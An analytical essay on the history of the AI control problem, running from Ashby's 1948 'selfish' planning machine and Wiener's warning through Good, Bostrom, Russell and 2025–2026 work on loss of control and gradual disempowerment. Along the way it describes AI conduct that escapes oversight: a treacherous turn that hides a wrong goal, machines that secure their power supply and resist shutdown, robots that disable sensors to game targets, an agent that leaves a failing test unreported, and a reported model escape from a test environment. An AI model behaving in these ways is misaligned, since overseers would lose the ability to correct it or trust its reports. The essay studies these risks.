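When a coding agent stops with 39 of 40 tests passing and doesn't say so, that is a small loss of control. Ashby imagined a very large one in the 1948 article that introduced the homeostat to engineers. *Electronic Engineering* published it in Britain, and the Australian magazine *Radio Science* reprinted it in June 1949. Near the end of the article, he describes people locking a planning machine's power switches permanently in the "on" position because by then this seems sensible.

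### Ashby's planning machine

When playing chess, a computer such as the ACE can examine many moves ahead, but unless it finds a forced mate, it has to judge the final position by criteria its designer supplied. Ashby concluded that its strategy could at best match its designer's, and that its thousandth game would be no better than its first. He called such a machine a "slave-brain". A perfected homeostat would receive only a signal for illegal moves and mates. At first it would play almost at random and very badly, but it would gradually drop losing lines of play, and its strategy could eventually become deeper than its designer's.

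Ashby underestimated computers that apply their designer's criteria. Such a computer can beat its designer by looking ten moves ahead when the designer sees only three. Samuel later got an ordinary computer to learn draughts. The important distinction is whether a machine changes its methods in response to results, and a computer can do that just as a homeostat can.

Ashby then imagined a much larger homeostat that took in tables of statistics and volumes of scientific facts. It might issue instructions that made little sense to the people carrying them out but gradually resolved the world's political and economic problems. He saw at least two disadvantages, the first of which was "temperament". A designer has to fix details such as the voltage on the valves without knowing their eventual effect, so one machine might try violent action first, while another might keep collecting information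 as long as any doubt remained.

Ashby thought the second disadvantage, "selfishness", was more serious. A homeostat responds to how an action affects its own state, whether or not the action benefits anyone else. Its trainers would condition it heavily to benefit people, but he thought a machine that developed its own powers was bound to recover from this. Its plans would pay increasing attention to power supplies and the price of valves. People would agree to bury it for safety, then to lock the switches, then to spend more of the national budget on it. They might not notice, among so many orders, that the valve factories now delivered straight into its repair gear, or that it no longer needed human attendants. Ashby suggested that the simplest way to find out how this would end was to "make the thing and see".

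Ashby did not explain why the conditioning would wear off. The homeostat he had built could not have lost its conditioning, because its limits were fixed. But a machine that ran an economy could keep the same limits and change its sensors. If it had to keep reported hunger below 2%, it could distribute more food or change how officials counted the hungry.

Pickering admires the homeostat because its designer did not have to work out its behaviour in detail. Ashby also saw this as its great strength, and in the same article he explained how it could leave people with no control. In his story, people keep adapting to the machine, and each step looks reasonable to them.

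### How a machine can outplay its designer

Ashby returned to chess in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He argued that a machine can take variety from a random source and keep whatever wins, much as natural selection does. This was his answer to the common objection that a machine cannot contain more than its designer put into it. At the end of his 1956 *Introduction*, he extended the argument from chess to intelligence in general. If solving problems mostly means selecting the right answer, then a machine that amplifies selection also amplifies intelligence. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* accordingly defines the process as raising the power of selection beyond the intelligence of whoever controls it.

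Suppose a designer has 1,024 possible chess strategies and no idea which is best. Picking the best one takes 10 bits of selection, which he cannot supply. But he can recognise a win, so he programs a computer to play each strategy 100 times against the same opponent and keep the most successful. At one second per game, this takes about 28 hours.

Like the controller C in Ashby's game, the designer names the target and leaves the responses to the regulator. He no longer needs to understand the winning strategy. But if he had told the computer to count captured pieces instead of wins, it would have found the strategy that captured the most pieces just as efficiently, even if that strategy usually lost. The more selection he leaves to the machine, the more harm a badly chosen target can do.

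### Wiener's condition

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that a machine must remain under our control because nothing comes out of it that we did not put in. Draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but warned that they may not do so until long after it has finished its task.

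Wiener based his argument on the principle that "human action is a feedback action". Preventing a disaster requires both a switch that would stop the machine and someone who knows when to use it. He compared paralysis with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. People who have an off switch but don't know what the machine is doing are like the patient with ataxia.

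One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sales fall to 6,000. If the owner checks the warehouse every week, he finds at most 28,000 unsold bottles and changes the target. If he checks after six months, he finds about 728,000. The target is equally wrong in both cases, but in the first he can correct it cheaply.

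This is the background to the most famous sentence in Wiener's article, which is conditional. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it starts, because it acts too quickly and irrevocably for us to get the data in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People often leave out the condition when they quote the sentence, and the rest can sound like a general rule that designers must state their goals perfectly.

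Wiener argued that getting the command right matters most when people cannot steer the machine once it is running. People can therefore reduce the danger by stating the purpose better or by making it possible to intervene again, whether by slowing the machine down, having it report what it does or making its actions reversible. Wiener also wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, which would help them intervene.

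Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor would have been a good example, though he did not mention it. He designed it to minimise the mean squared error, but he wanted hits. That mismatch did little harm, because he tested the method on recorded flights before anyone built a weapon around it.

The article also covers a difficulty that a better statement of purpose would not remove: people have trouble controlling processes much slower than themselves, as well as much faster ones. Wiener's example was science, in which 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so each scientist sees only a small part of what the work leads to. He did not accept that we should always use new powers as fast as we can.

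The other difficulty is that an intelligent machine may not obey. Wiener compared such machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and subservient. He thought complete intelligence was incompatible with complete subservience, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Taken literally, this conflicts with his famous sentence, because choosing the right purpose would be little use if the machine did not serve it. But a slave already had purposes of his own, whereas a designer may be able to choose a machine's purposes, so the comparison does not prove that a machine cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

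### The creature and the last invention

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener put the problem in religious terms, asking whether a creator can play a meaningful game with his own creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The contest is a sham if God is all-powerful, but the inventor of a game-playing machine has limited power and can lose to it.

Wiener's explanation of how a program can beat its inventor at a game involves no mysterious powers. The program scores each legal move by features such as the pieces it wins or loses, the mobility it leaves and the number of squares it commands, then plays the move with the highest score. It learns if it adjusts this scoring to do better by some criterion, such as winning. The inventor can lose even if he wrote every rule, because he did not choose the scoring that the program ends up using.

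Later in the book, Wiener noted that people usually plan up to a certain point, see what happens and then plan again. Someone who hands the whole process to an automatic goal-seeking machine must instead foresee every step in advance, so errors of foresight have much worse consequences. His 1960 warning described the same condition, which is a good reason not to hand over the whole process.

The following year the statistician I. J. Good, who had belonged to the Ratio Club with Ashby and Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first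 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

With that proviso, Good hoped to learn from the machine how to control it, whereas Wiener expected people to choose its purpose or keep the ability to intervene. But we could safely rely on the machine's advice only if it were already docile, so someone would have to solve at least part of the problem first. Good suggested no way to do this. He expected the machine to be a large artificial neural network that an instructor would teach like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. This is close to the conditioning that Ashby had expected a powerful machine to outgrow.

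Good was hopeful anyway, and he opened by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. In 1998, according to the journalist James Barrat, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

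### Bostrom's case for getting the goal right first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the control problem widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He quotes Good's definition in the first chapter and Wiener's sentence in an endnote, where he treats Wiener as an exception because early researchers mostly ignored the risks.

Bostrom argues, in effect, that Wiener's condition is likely to hold, because a machine that can improve itself may become far more capable than people before they can react. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with the wrong goal behaves well while it is weak, because its operators would otherwise change it, and stops once they no longer can. This is worse than the missing signal in Wiener's bottle factory, where the operators could learn the truth by visiting the warehouse, because the machine's good behaviour during testing is misleading. Such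 a machine is more like Wiener's Manichaean devil, which bluffs, than like a machine that is merely too fast.

Bostrom divides the remedies into limiting what a machine can do and shaping what it is trying to do. The first group includes isolating the machine and installing tripwires that shut it down. He considers these temporary at best, because people will eventually want to use a superintelligent machine and cannot keep it locked up forever. He thinks a lasting solution has to come from the machine's goals. He does not expect anyone to write those goals out in full, and explores ways for the machine to work out what people would want if they had thought about it more carefully.

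If Bostrom is right about speed and deception, his conclusion follows from Wiener's sentence. If capabilities grow more slowly, or if people find reliable ways to inspect a machine, they can rely more on steering it. The disagreement is therefore about how machines will develop and how well people can observe them, and a better definition of the goal would not settle it.

### Russell's uncertain machine

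The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" as a description of how most AI works. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls this the "standard model", in which a person specifies an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell compares it to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, so his food turned to gold too.

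Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence about what they want.

Suppose an assistant could reorganise a factory. It estimates a 60% chance that this would benefit the owner by £10,000 and a 40% chance that it would cost him £12,000. If it acts at once, the expected benefit is 0.6 × £10,000 − 0.4 × £12,000 = £1,200. If the owner knows which case is true, the assistant should ask first, because he will approve the plan only if it would benefit him, which raises the expected benefit to 0.6 × £10,000 = £6,000.

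This result depends on what the owner knows and how long he takes.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a benefit, and the owner knows which case is true | £1,200 | £6,000 |
| 60% chance of a benefit, but the owner can only toss a coin | £1,200 | £600 |
| 98% chance of a benefit, the owner knows, but waiting costs £500 | £9,560 | £9,300 |

In the second row, the owner has a switch but no useful information, like Wiener's patient with ataxia. In the third row, he knows the answer but takes too long to give it. Russell's design therefore still depends on Wiener's two conditions, data and time, although it was meant to avoid his problem. People still need to be able to intervene, but Russell's machine has a reason to preserve that ability for as long as their answers are worth waiting for.

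Another danger in the third row is that the 98% might be wrong. In 2018 the researcher Ryan Carey pointed out that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences can become confident in the wrong answer and stop deferring to people, so uncertainty is a safeguard only if the machine is uncertain about the right things.

Russell's proposal is much closer to steering than fixing a goal in advance is, because people keep correcting the machine's estimate of what they want. But while the musician and Pask's Musicolour were meant to change each other equally, Russell wants the machine to adapt to people. He worries that it might instead change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. This asymmetry is a strength, because although a musician may enjoy being led somewhere unexpected, the factory's owner probably does not want an assistant that changes his preferences so that he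 likes losing money.

### The designer's point of view

Wiener and his successors often tell stories about wishes gone wrong, such as Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a broom will not stop fetching water. Adam Elkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), observes that this is a story from the designer's point of view. It follows the person who gave the order and regrets it, and leaves out anyone else whose home the water might damage.

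Elkus takes an alternative from the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity, who tells the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop. She cannot afford security software and has no time to learn how to use the free kind, and someone ends up secretly recording her through her camera and microphone. Her story does not require a machine to escape from its designer. Elkus argues that computer security developed around protecting armies and large organisations from foreign spies, so its experts tend to recommend tools too complicated for people like her.

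The criticism fits Bostrom's definition of the control problem well. He describes it as a problem between the project that builds a superintelligence and the system it builds, and he treats conflicts between the project's sponsors and its developers as a separate problem. Most people are neither sponsors nor developers. Russell does consider everyone's preferences and discusses how a machine should weigh them against one another. But in the factory example, the owner has the switch. The assistant might take into account the preferences of a worker who would lose her job in the reorganisation, but she cannot stop the assistant.

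The criticism fits Wiener less well. He asked whether the rules of a computerised war game would match "what we actually wish for our country", and his "we" hides disagreements about what people wish. But ten years earlier, in his reply to Dubarle, he had feared above all that some people would use machines to control the rest. Elkus acknowledges that Wiener anticipated the question of whose intentions a machine serves, but says Wiener did not make it central.

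Elkus draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner to argue that asking who designed a machine also has limits. The biographer Robert Caro claimed that the planner Robert Moses had ordered low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and therefore poor and Black passengers, away from the beaches. Later researchers discredited the claim, though not the evidence of Moses's prejudice. What the bridges did is a separate question from what Moses intended, and in the same way, a company with good intentions could still build a machine that nobody can control.

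Winner's account of lost control is gloomier than Wiener's and involves no rebellion. People adopt a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it, and then reorganise their lives to keep it running. Elkus describes users who work around a fault in a program for so long that they forget it is a fault. Armies that buy computers to decentralise decisions may find generals commanding corporals by video link. Ashby's locked switches fit this account as well as Wiener's. Ashby thought the machine's selfishness would drive the process, but most of the steps could equally happen with an ordinary machine that people had come to rely on.

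Elkus is less persuasive about the later writers on superintelligence. He says they have imagined an adversary so powerful that nothing could stop it, and he mocks Roko's Basilisk, an internet thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The Basilisk is easy to mock, but Wiener's argument does not depend on it. Elkus himself mentions programs that "learned" to walk by exploiting errors in a simulator, and robots that disabled their own sensors so that there seemed to be no work left. These are ordinary machines with badly chosen targets, and the robots have the same sensor problem that Ashby's planning machine would have had.

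### What passed from one writer to the next

The published citations make a shorter chain than the similarities suggest.

| Text | Earlier warnings it names |
|---|---|
| Ashby's article, 1948 | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | The novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines might take control |
| Good, 1965 | Three of his own earlier papers, and science fiction in general |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Good and Wiener, among others |
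| Russell, 2019 | Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good and Bostrom, among others |

Bostrom and Russell both acknowledged that a founder of cybernetics had stated their problem in 1960. This is good evidence that Wiener's warning survived, but weaker evidence that their theories came from cybernetics, because writers often find their predecessors after they have had the idea. Russell's standard model describes the practice of choosing a quantity and then looking for the best way to increase or reduce it, which is common to AI, statistics, economics and control engineering. Wiener's predictor is an early example, but it was not the first, and the other examples did not all derive from it.

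Good's place in this line of influence is less clear. His references include Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, Walter's *The Living Brain* and a paper by Pask, but nothing by Wiener, though the two had been in contact. When he introduces the intelligence explosion, he cites only himself. He could have heard Ashby's fears about selfish machines at the Ratio Club, which both attended. His remark about docility would fit that, but their shared attendance does not prove that Ashby influenced him.

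The citations don't show that Bostrom's book drew on Ashby's article, but both describe machines that secure their own power supply and make themselves hard to switch off. Ashby derived this behaviour from a machine that keeps its own variables within limits. Bostrom argues that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so even a machine built only to make paperclips would have a reason to protect itself. The two writers reached the same conclusion from different premises, which is a reason to take it seriously.

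In hindsight, earlier writing can also seem to anticipate an idea more than it did. An online post, *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion*, quotes McCulloch on von Neumann's proposal for a machine that could collect parts and assemble a copy of itself. McCulloch observed that simple machines generally make things simpler than themselves, but that sufficiently complex machines don't have this limit. That removes one objection to Good's argument. But an intelligence explosion requires each machine to design a more intelligent one, and a machine that only makes exact copies of itself never does this.

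## Defining control over AI in 2025 and 2026

Wiener, Bostrom and Russell all asked how people could keep control over a machine. Many later writers have warned about losing control of AI without explaining what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues worried that such writers might be trying to solve an undefined problem, and drew on Ashby, Beer and management theory to define control. They defined someone as being in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably.

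Under this definition, whoever is in control must set the goal as well as achieve it, though they may use a machine or other people to achieve it. A thermostat is not in control, because a person chose its target temperature. The definition also excludes outcomes that will happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that a person cannot achieve reliably, such as winning the lottery.

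### A delivery company on a bad day

Their main example is a company that uses trucks to deliver parcels on time and at a reasonable cost. To be in control, the company must meet four conditions.

It must be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, the company has to abandon its plan to send a truck that way and use another form of transport, deliver later or cancel. If it could not change its plan, it would fail at the larger goal by sticking to a smaller one.

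It also needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A driver who has forgotten his glasses may not see a child in the road. If he is drunk, he may see the child but not decide to brake, and if the brakes fail, his decision makes no difference. The company has its own loop. It might learn from barcode scans that parcels are late, decide that drivers need more encouragement, and offer them a bonus.

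The third condition is requisite variety. If one truck skids off the road, the company can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, no response will get the parcels delivered on time. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A company that has ten spare trucks but never pays anyone to drive them has variety only in what it can do.

They use the word "variety" more loosely than Ashby did. They say that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, but it lacks power. They also say that a system's variety must match its environment's, which overstates the law in the same way as Pickering and the "agent cybernetics" paper do. The variety a system needs also depends on how strict its goal is. A company that promises delivery by Friday needs fewer responses than one that promises delivery by nine tomorrow morning.

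Finally, the goals of the company's parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own. If a driver steals the truck, control of it passes from the company to the driver. If the company pays a bonus for each parcel scanned at the right address, a driver can earn the bonus by scanning the parcels there and then keeping them. The driver's other goals, such as learning the guitar at weekends, do not matter to the company.

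### Losing control while the machine obeys

Most definitions of "loss of control" describe an AI system that people can no longer restrain or oversee. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to keep doing, such as eating, seeing their friends and running a business. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a good harvest. Similarly, people could command every AI system perfectly and still lose what they wanted the systems for.

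The payments company Klarna came close to this. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. The assistant answered routine questions in under two minutes, compared with an average of 11 minutes for human staff. Klarna cut its workforce, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company began hiring again. For a while, Klarna could not reliably give its customers good service, even though the assistant had not rebelled and the company could have switched it off at any time.

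Control over a machine and control over what people care about can therefore come apart.

| | People keep what they care about | People lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does what its owner asks | A route planner helps a driver avoid a closed road | Klarna's assistant answers quickly, but the service gets worse |
| The AI does something else | Air Canada's chatbot promises a discount against company policy, and the airline keeps flying | A superintelligent machine resists correction and takes resources that people need |

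The table partly supports the adaptation reading. If people can keep what they care about without commanding every machine, they may be able to live with machines they do not fully understand. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who moves a flock without directing each sheep. Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that nobody can control a complex social system from outside, and that outsiders can only disturb it and attune themselves to how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that what they call control uses much the same methods, watching a system and shaping its conditions.

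That is a good reply about methods, and it would apply to much of what Pickering admires. But their definition always starts from somebody's goal, whereas Pask's musician could enjoy Musicolour because neither he nor the machine had one.

The definition is just as useful to the domination reading, because it makes control relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. The invented company that cut its couriers' pay from £5 to £4 was in control of its deliveries, while its couriers had less control over their incomes. Chin and colleagues write that a union gives drivers more options, and that managers can therefore see it as a source of misalignment. A manager might well see a union this way, but the drivers would say the company was misaligned with them. Chin and colleagues accept that being in control does not make someone's goals good.

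A more serious problem is that Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what is plausible and reliable. In one of their examples of changing a goal, a job applicant stops looking for work after repeated rejections and claims unemployment benefits. If AI had taken the jobs, this person would have lost something important but could still count as being in control. Chin and colleagues could reply that the applicant has lost control of a higher goal, such as doing useful work, but people lower their higher goals too. To detect this kind of loss, a researcher would have to compare what people want now with what they wanted when they had more choices.

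### Gradual disempowerment

A year and a half earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had described in *Gradual Disempowerment* how everyone might lose control in this way without any machine seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people can influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaces most of that labour, this dependence disappears, and voting, striking and consumer choice become weaker too.

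Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year in tax, £60 billion of it from wages. If everyone stops work for a month, it loses £5 billion in wage tax. After automation, only £6 billion a year comes from wages, so the same strike costs the government £500 million. The lost wage tax now gives it a tenth as much reason to address the same complaint.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Companies that grow rich from AI can then pay to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to resist. People might remain comfortable but lose influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines can use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible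 plan to prevent it.

This scenario resembles Ashby's story of the planning machine, but Ashby blamed a selfish machine, whereas here every machine might do exactly what its owner asks. The scenario also casts doubt on Tiqqun's view that a ruler who listens to people is only collecting information to control them better. A ruler who needs information and labour from people has a reason to treat them tolerably, and may treat them worse once he no longer needs either.

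*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This looks reasonable so far, but the political half of the argument is less certain. Oil revenue also lets a government depend less on its citizens' work. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they have bargaining power may therefore survive the loss of that power. Norwegians, however, still had jobs and could strike.

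Chin and colleagues cite this work when they discuss humanity as a whole, but they treat loss of control as more ordinary. People miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections, and usually they recover. Klarna, for example, could hire people again because some still knew how to do the job.

### Control over whom

So far, more control has seemed better, at least for whoever has it. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, disagrees. He distinguishes five aspects of control:

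- whether something follows a person's values or instructions
- whether the person understands it
- whether they can monitor it
- whether they can intervene
- whether they can change or stop it

These may belong to different people. An engineer may understand a model that only a manager can switch off.

Nyholm argues that self-control is good, perhaps even for its own sake, while complete control over another person is wrong. If an AI system is like an extension of its user, controlling it may be a kind of self-control. Wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person is more troubling, because of what that control represents. His example is Elon Musk's promise in 2021 that the Tesla Bot would be slow enough to outrun and weak enough to overpower.

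This argument depends on what a robot symbolises, so a manufacturer could avoid much of the problem by making robots that do not resemble people. It is also sometimes right to exert considerable control over another person, as when a parent stops a toddler from running into the road. The argument would be much stronger if the machine could itself be harmed.

Nyholm's distinction is more useful for asking whose self-control is involved. When a delivery company uses software to plan its work, it controls itself better, but it may also control its drivers more closely. The drivers could reasonably see the software as a boss, even if the company sees it as a tool of self-discipline.

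In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) use Beer's viable system model in a study of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI developers. They ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than which model is most capable. Beer looked at firms the same way. This approach also leads them to ask what an organisation is for and who decides, which Beer would have called a System Five question.

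According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could not declare that it had reached AGI until it had generated $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work depended on that declaration. Fletcher and Khan think such a threshold could reward the companies for delaying the announcement or keeping the definition vague. The agreement also illustrates Ulrich's criticism of Beer, because it shows that two companies can settle a question of purpose by contract without consulting anyone else affected by the result.

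### Two statements from November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four parts:

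- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first item combines command and steering. Deciding what AI should do is command, while watching and correcting it is steering. Reports and independent checks provide information for steering, much like the unannounced visits Beer wanted head office to make. Keeping AI from bad actors is also command, but over people.

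Burnham's principle concerns control over AI systems, so Klarna's assistant would have satisfied it even while customers were getting poor service. Gradual disempowerment could also happen without violating the principle if every system obeyed a human owner. The principle refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. Burnham partly addresses this by saying elected governments should shape AI's future, but a company could follow his principle while giving the public no say.

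"Always" is the hardest word in Burnham's principle to defend. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody has absolute control over anything, because no control loop is perfect and no system can respond to every disturbance. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The principle can therefore be a reason not to build a system, but it can't guarantee that people will control the system once it exists.

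OpenAI described its own methods in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the public can. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

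A fast stop is useful only if someone knows when to use it, as Wiener argued with his comparison to ataxia. If a monitor takes an hour to detect a problem and an employee takes ten minutes to decide what to do, a 35-second stop accounts for less than 1% of the total delay. OpenAI has also worked on detecting problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

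| Measure | Kind of control | Who exercises it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what AI should do | Command | Burnham says "we", and elsewhere elected governments |
| Reporting incidents | Information for steering | Developers report, and governments may respond |
| Stopping a model's output | Command, given in response to monitoring | OpenAI's staff |
| Reviewing a model before wider use | Command, by granting or refusing permission | OpenAI |
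| Pausing training after an incident | Steering | OpenAI |

The reviews also change over time. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run, and that it expected its guidelines for these documents to evolve. OpenAI therefore commands each training run, but it steers the rules for those runs by revising them over time. The company that wants to train the model holds both kinds of control, and Burnham's independent experts would be a check on that.

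### When people cannot afford a mistake

Anyone who relies on trial and error assumes that they will survive the errors. Ashby's homeostat had the same limitation, since it could not avoid a dangerous setting without first trying it. Suppose one setting in five works, one in twenty destroys the machine, and the others do no harm. If the machine tries settings at random until it either finds one that works or is destroyed, its chance of success is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. The remaining 20% chance of destruction is a high risk to take when the experiment is on a whole society.

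Errors that a society could survive individually can also add up to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. People who corrected only the errors that had already done serious harm might not notice the danger in time.

Trial and error also depends on the other system not resisting correction. Unlike the Colorado River, whose sediment engineers can observe, a capable AI system might hide its mistakes, like Wiener's Manichaean devil or the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of monitoring among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

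Correction can go wrong even without deliberate deceit. Suppose a model has ten bad habits and a monitor can detect eight. The developer removes those eight, and the monitor then finds none. The model is better than before, but it still has two habits that the monitor cannot detect, and the developer may now trust it too much.

The best reply is that people do not have to experiment blindly. Chin and colleagues aim to make sure that people can recover from failures, rather than to prevent every one. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers might still have survived. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to give AI more responsibility in small steps, go back a step if it does worse than whatever it replaced, and keep a way to manage without it. If such precautions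 cut the fatal settings in the homeostat example from one in twenty to one in a thousand, the chance of success rises from 80% to 99.5%.

Going back to working without AI becomes harder as people lose practice. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people worked on fractions with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. An organisation that wants the option of going back therefore has to let its staff keep doing some of the work themselves.

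Command is also vulnerable to fatal errors, because someone who fixes a goal and cannot intervene later gets only one try. The possibility of a fatal error is therefore a reason not to run certain machines at all, rather than a reason to prefer command to steering. But steering alone cannot produce that prohibition, because it depends on learning from errors, and a fatal error leaves no one to learn from it.

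The reply is weaker against a machine that resists correction. Chin and colleagues leave the study of opponents that react for future work. People can use checks that the machine cannot influence, and can stop while they still understand it well enough to detect misbehavior, but both methods may fail as machines become more capable.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is encouraging up to a point, because the company noticed an error and survived it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment, and that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. But a company can learn only from the escapes it notices, which are likely to be the less skilful ones.
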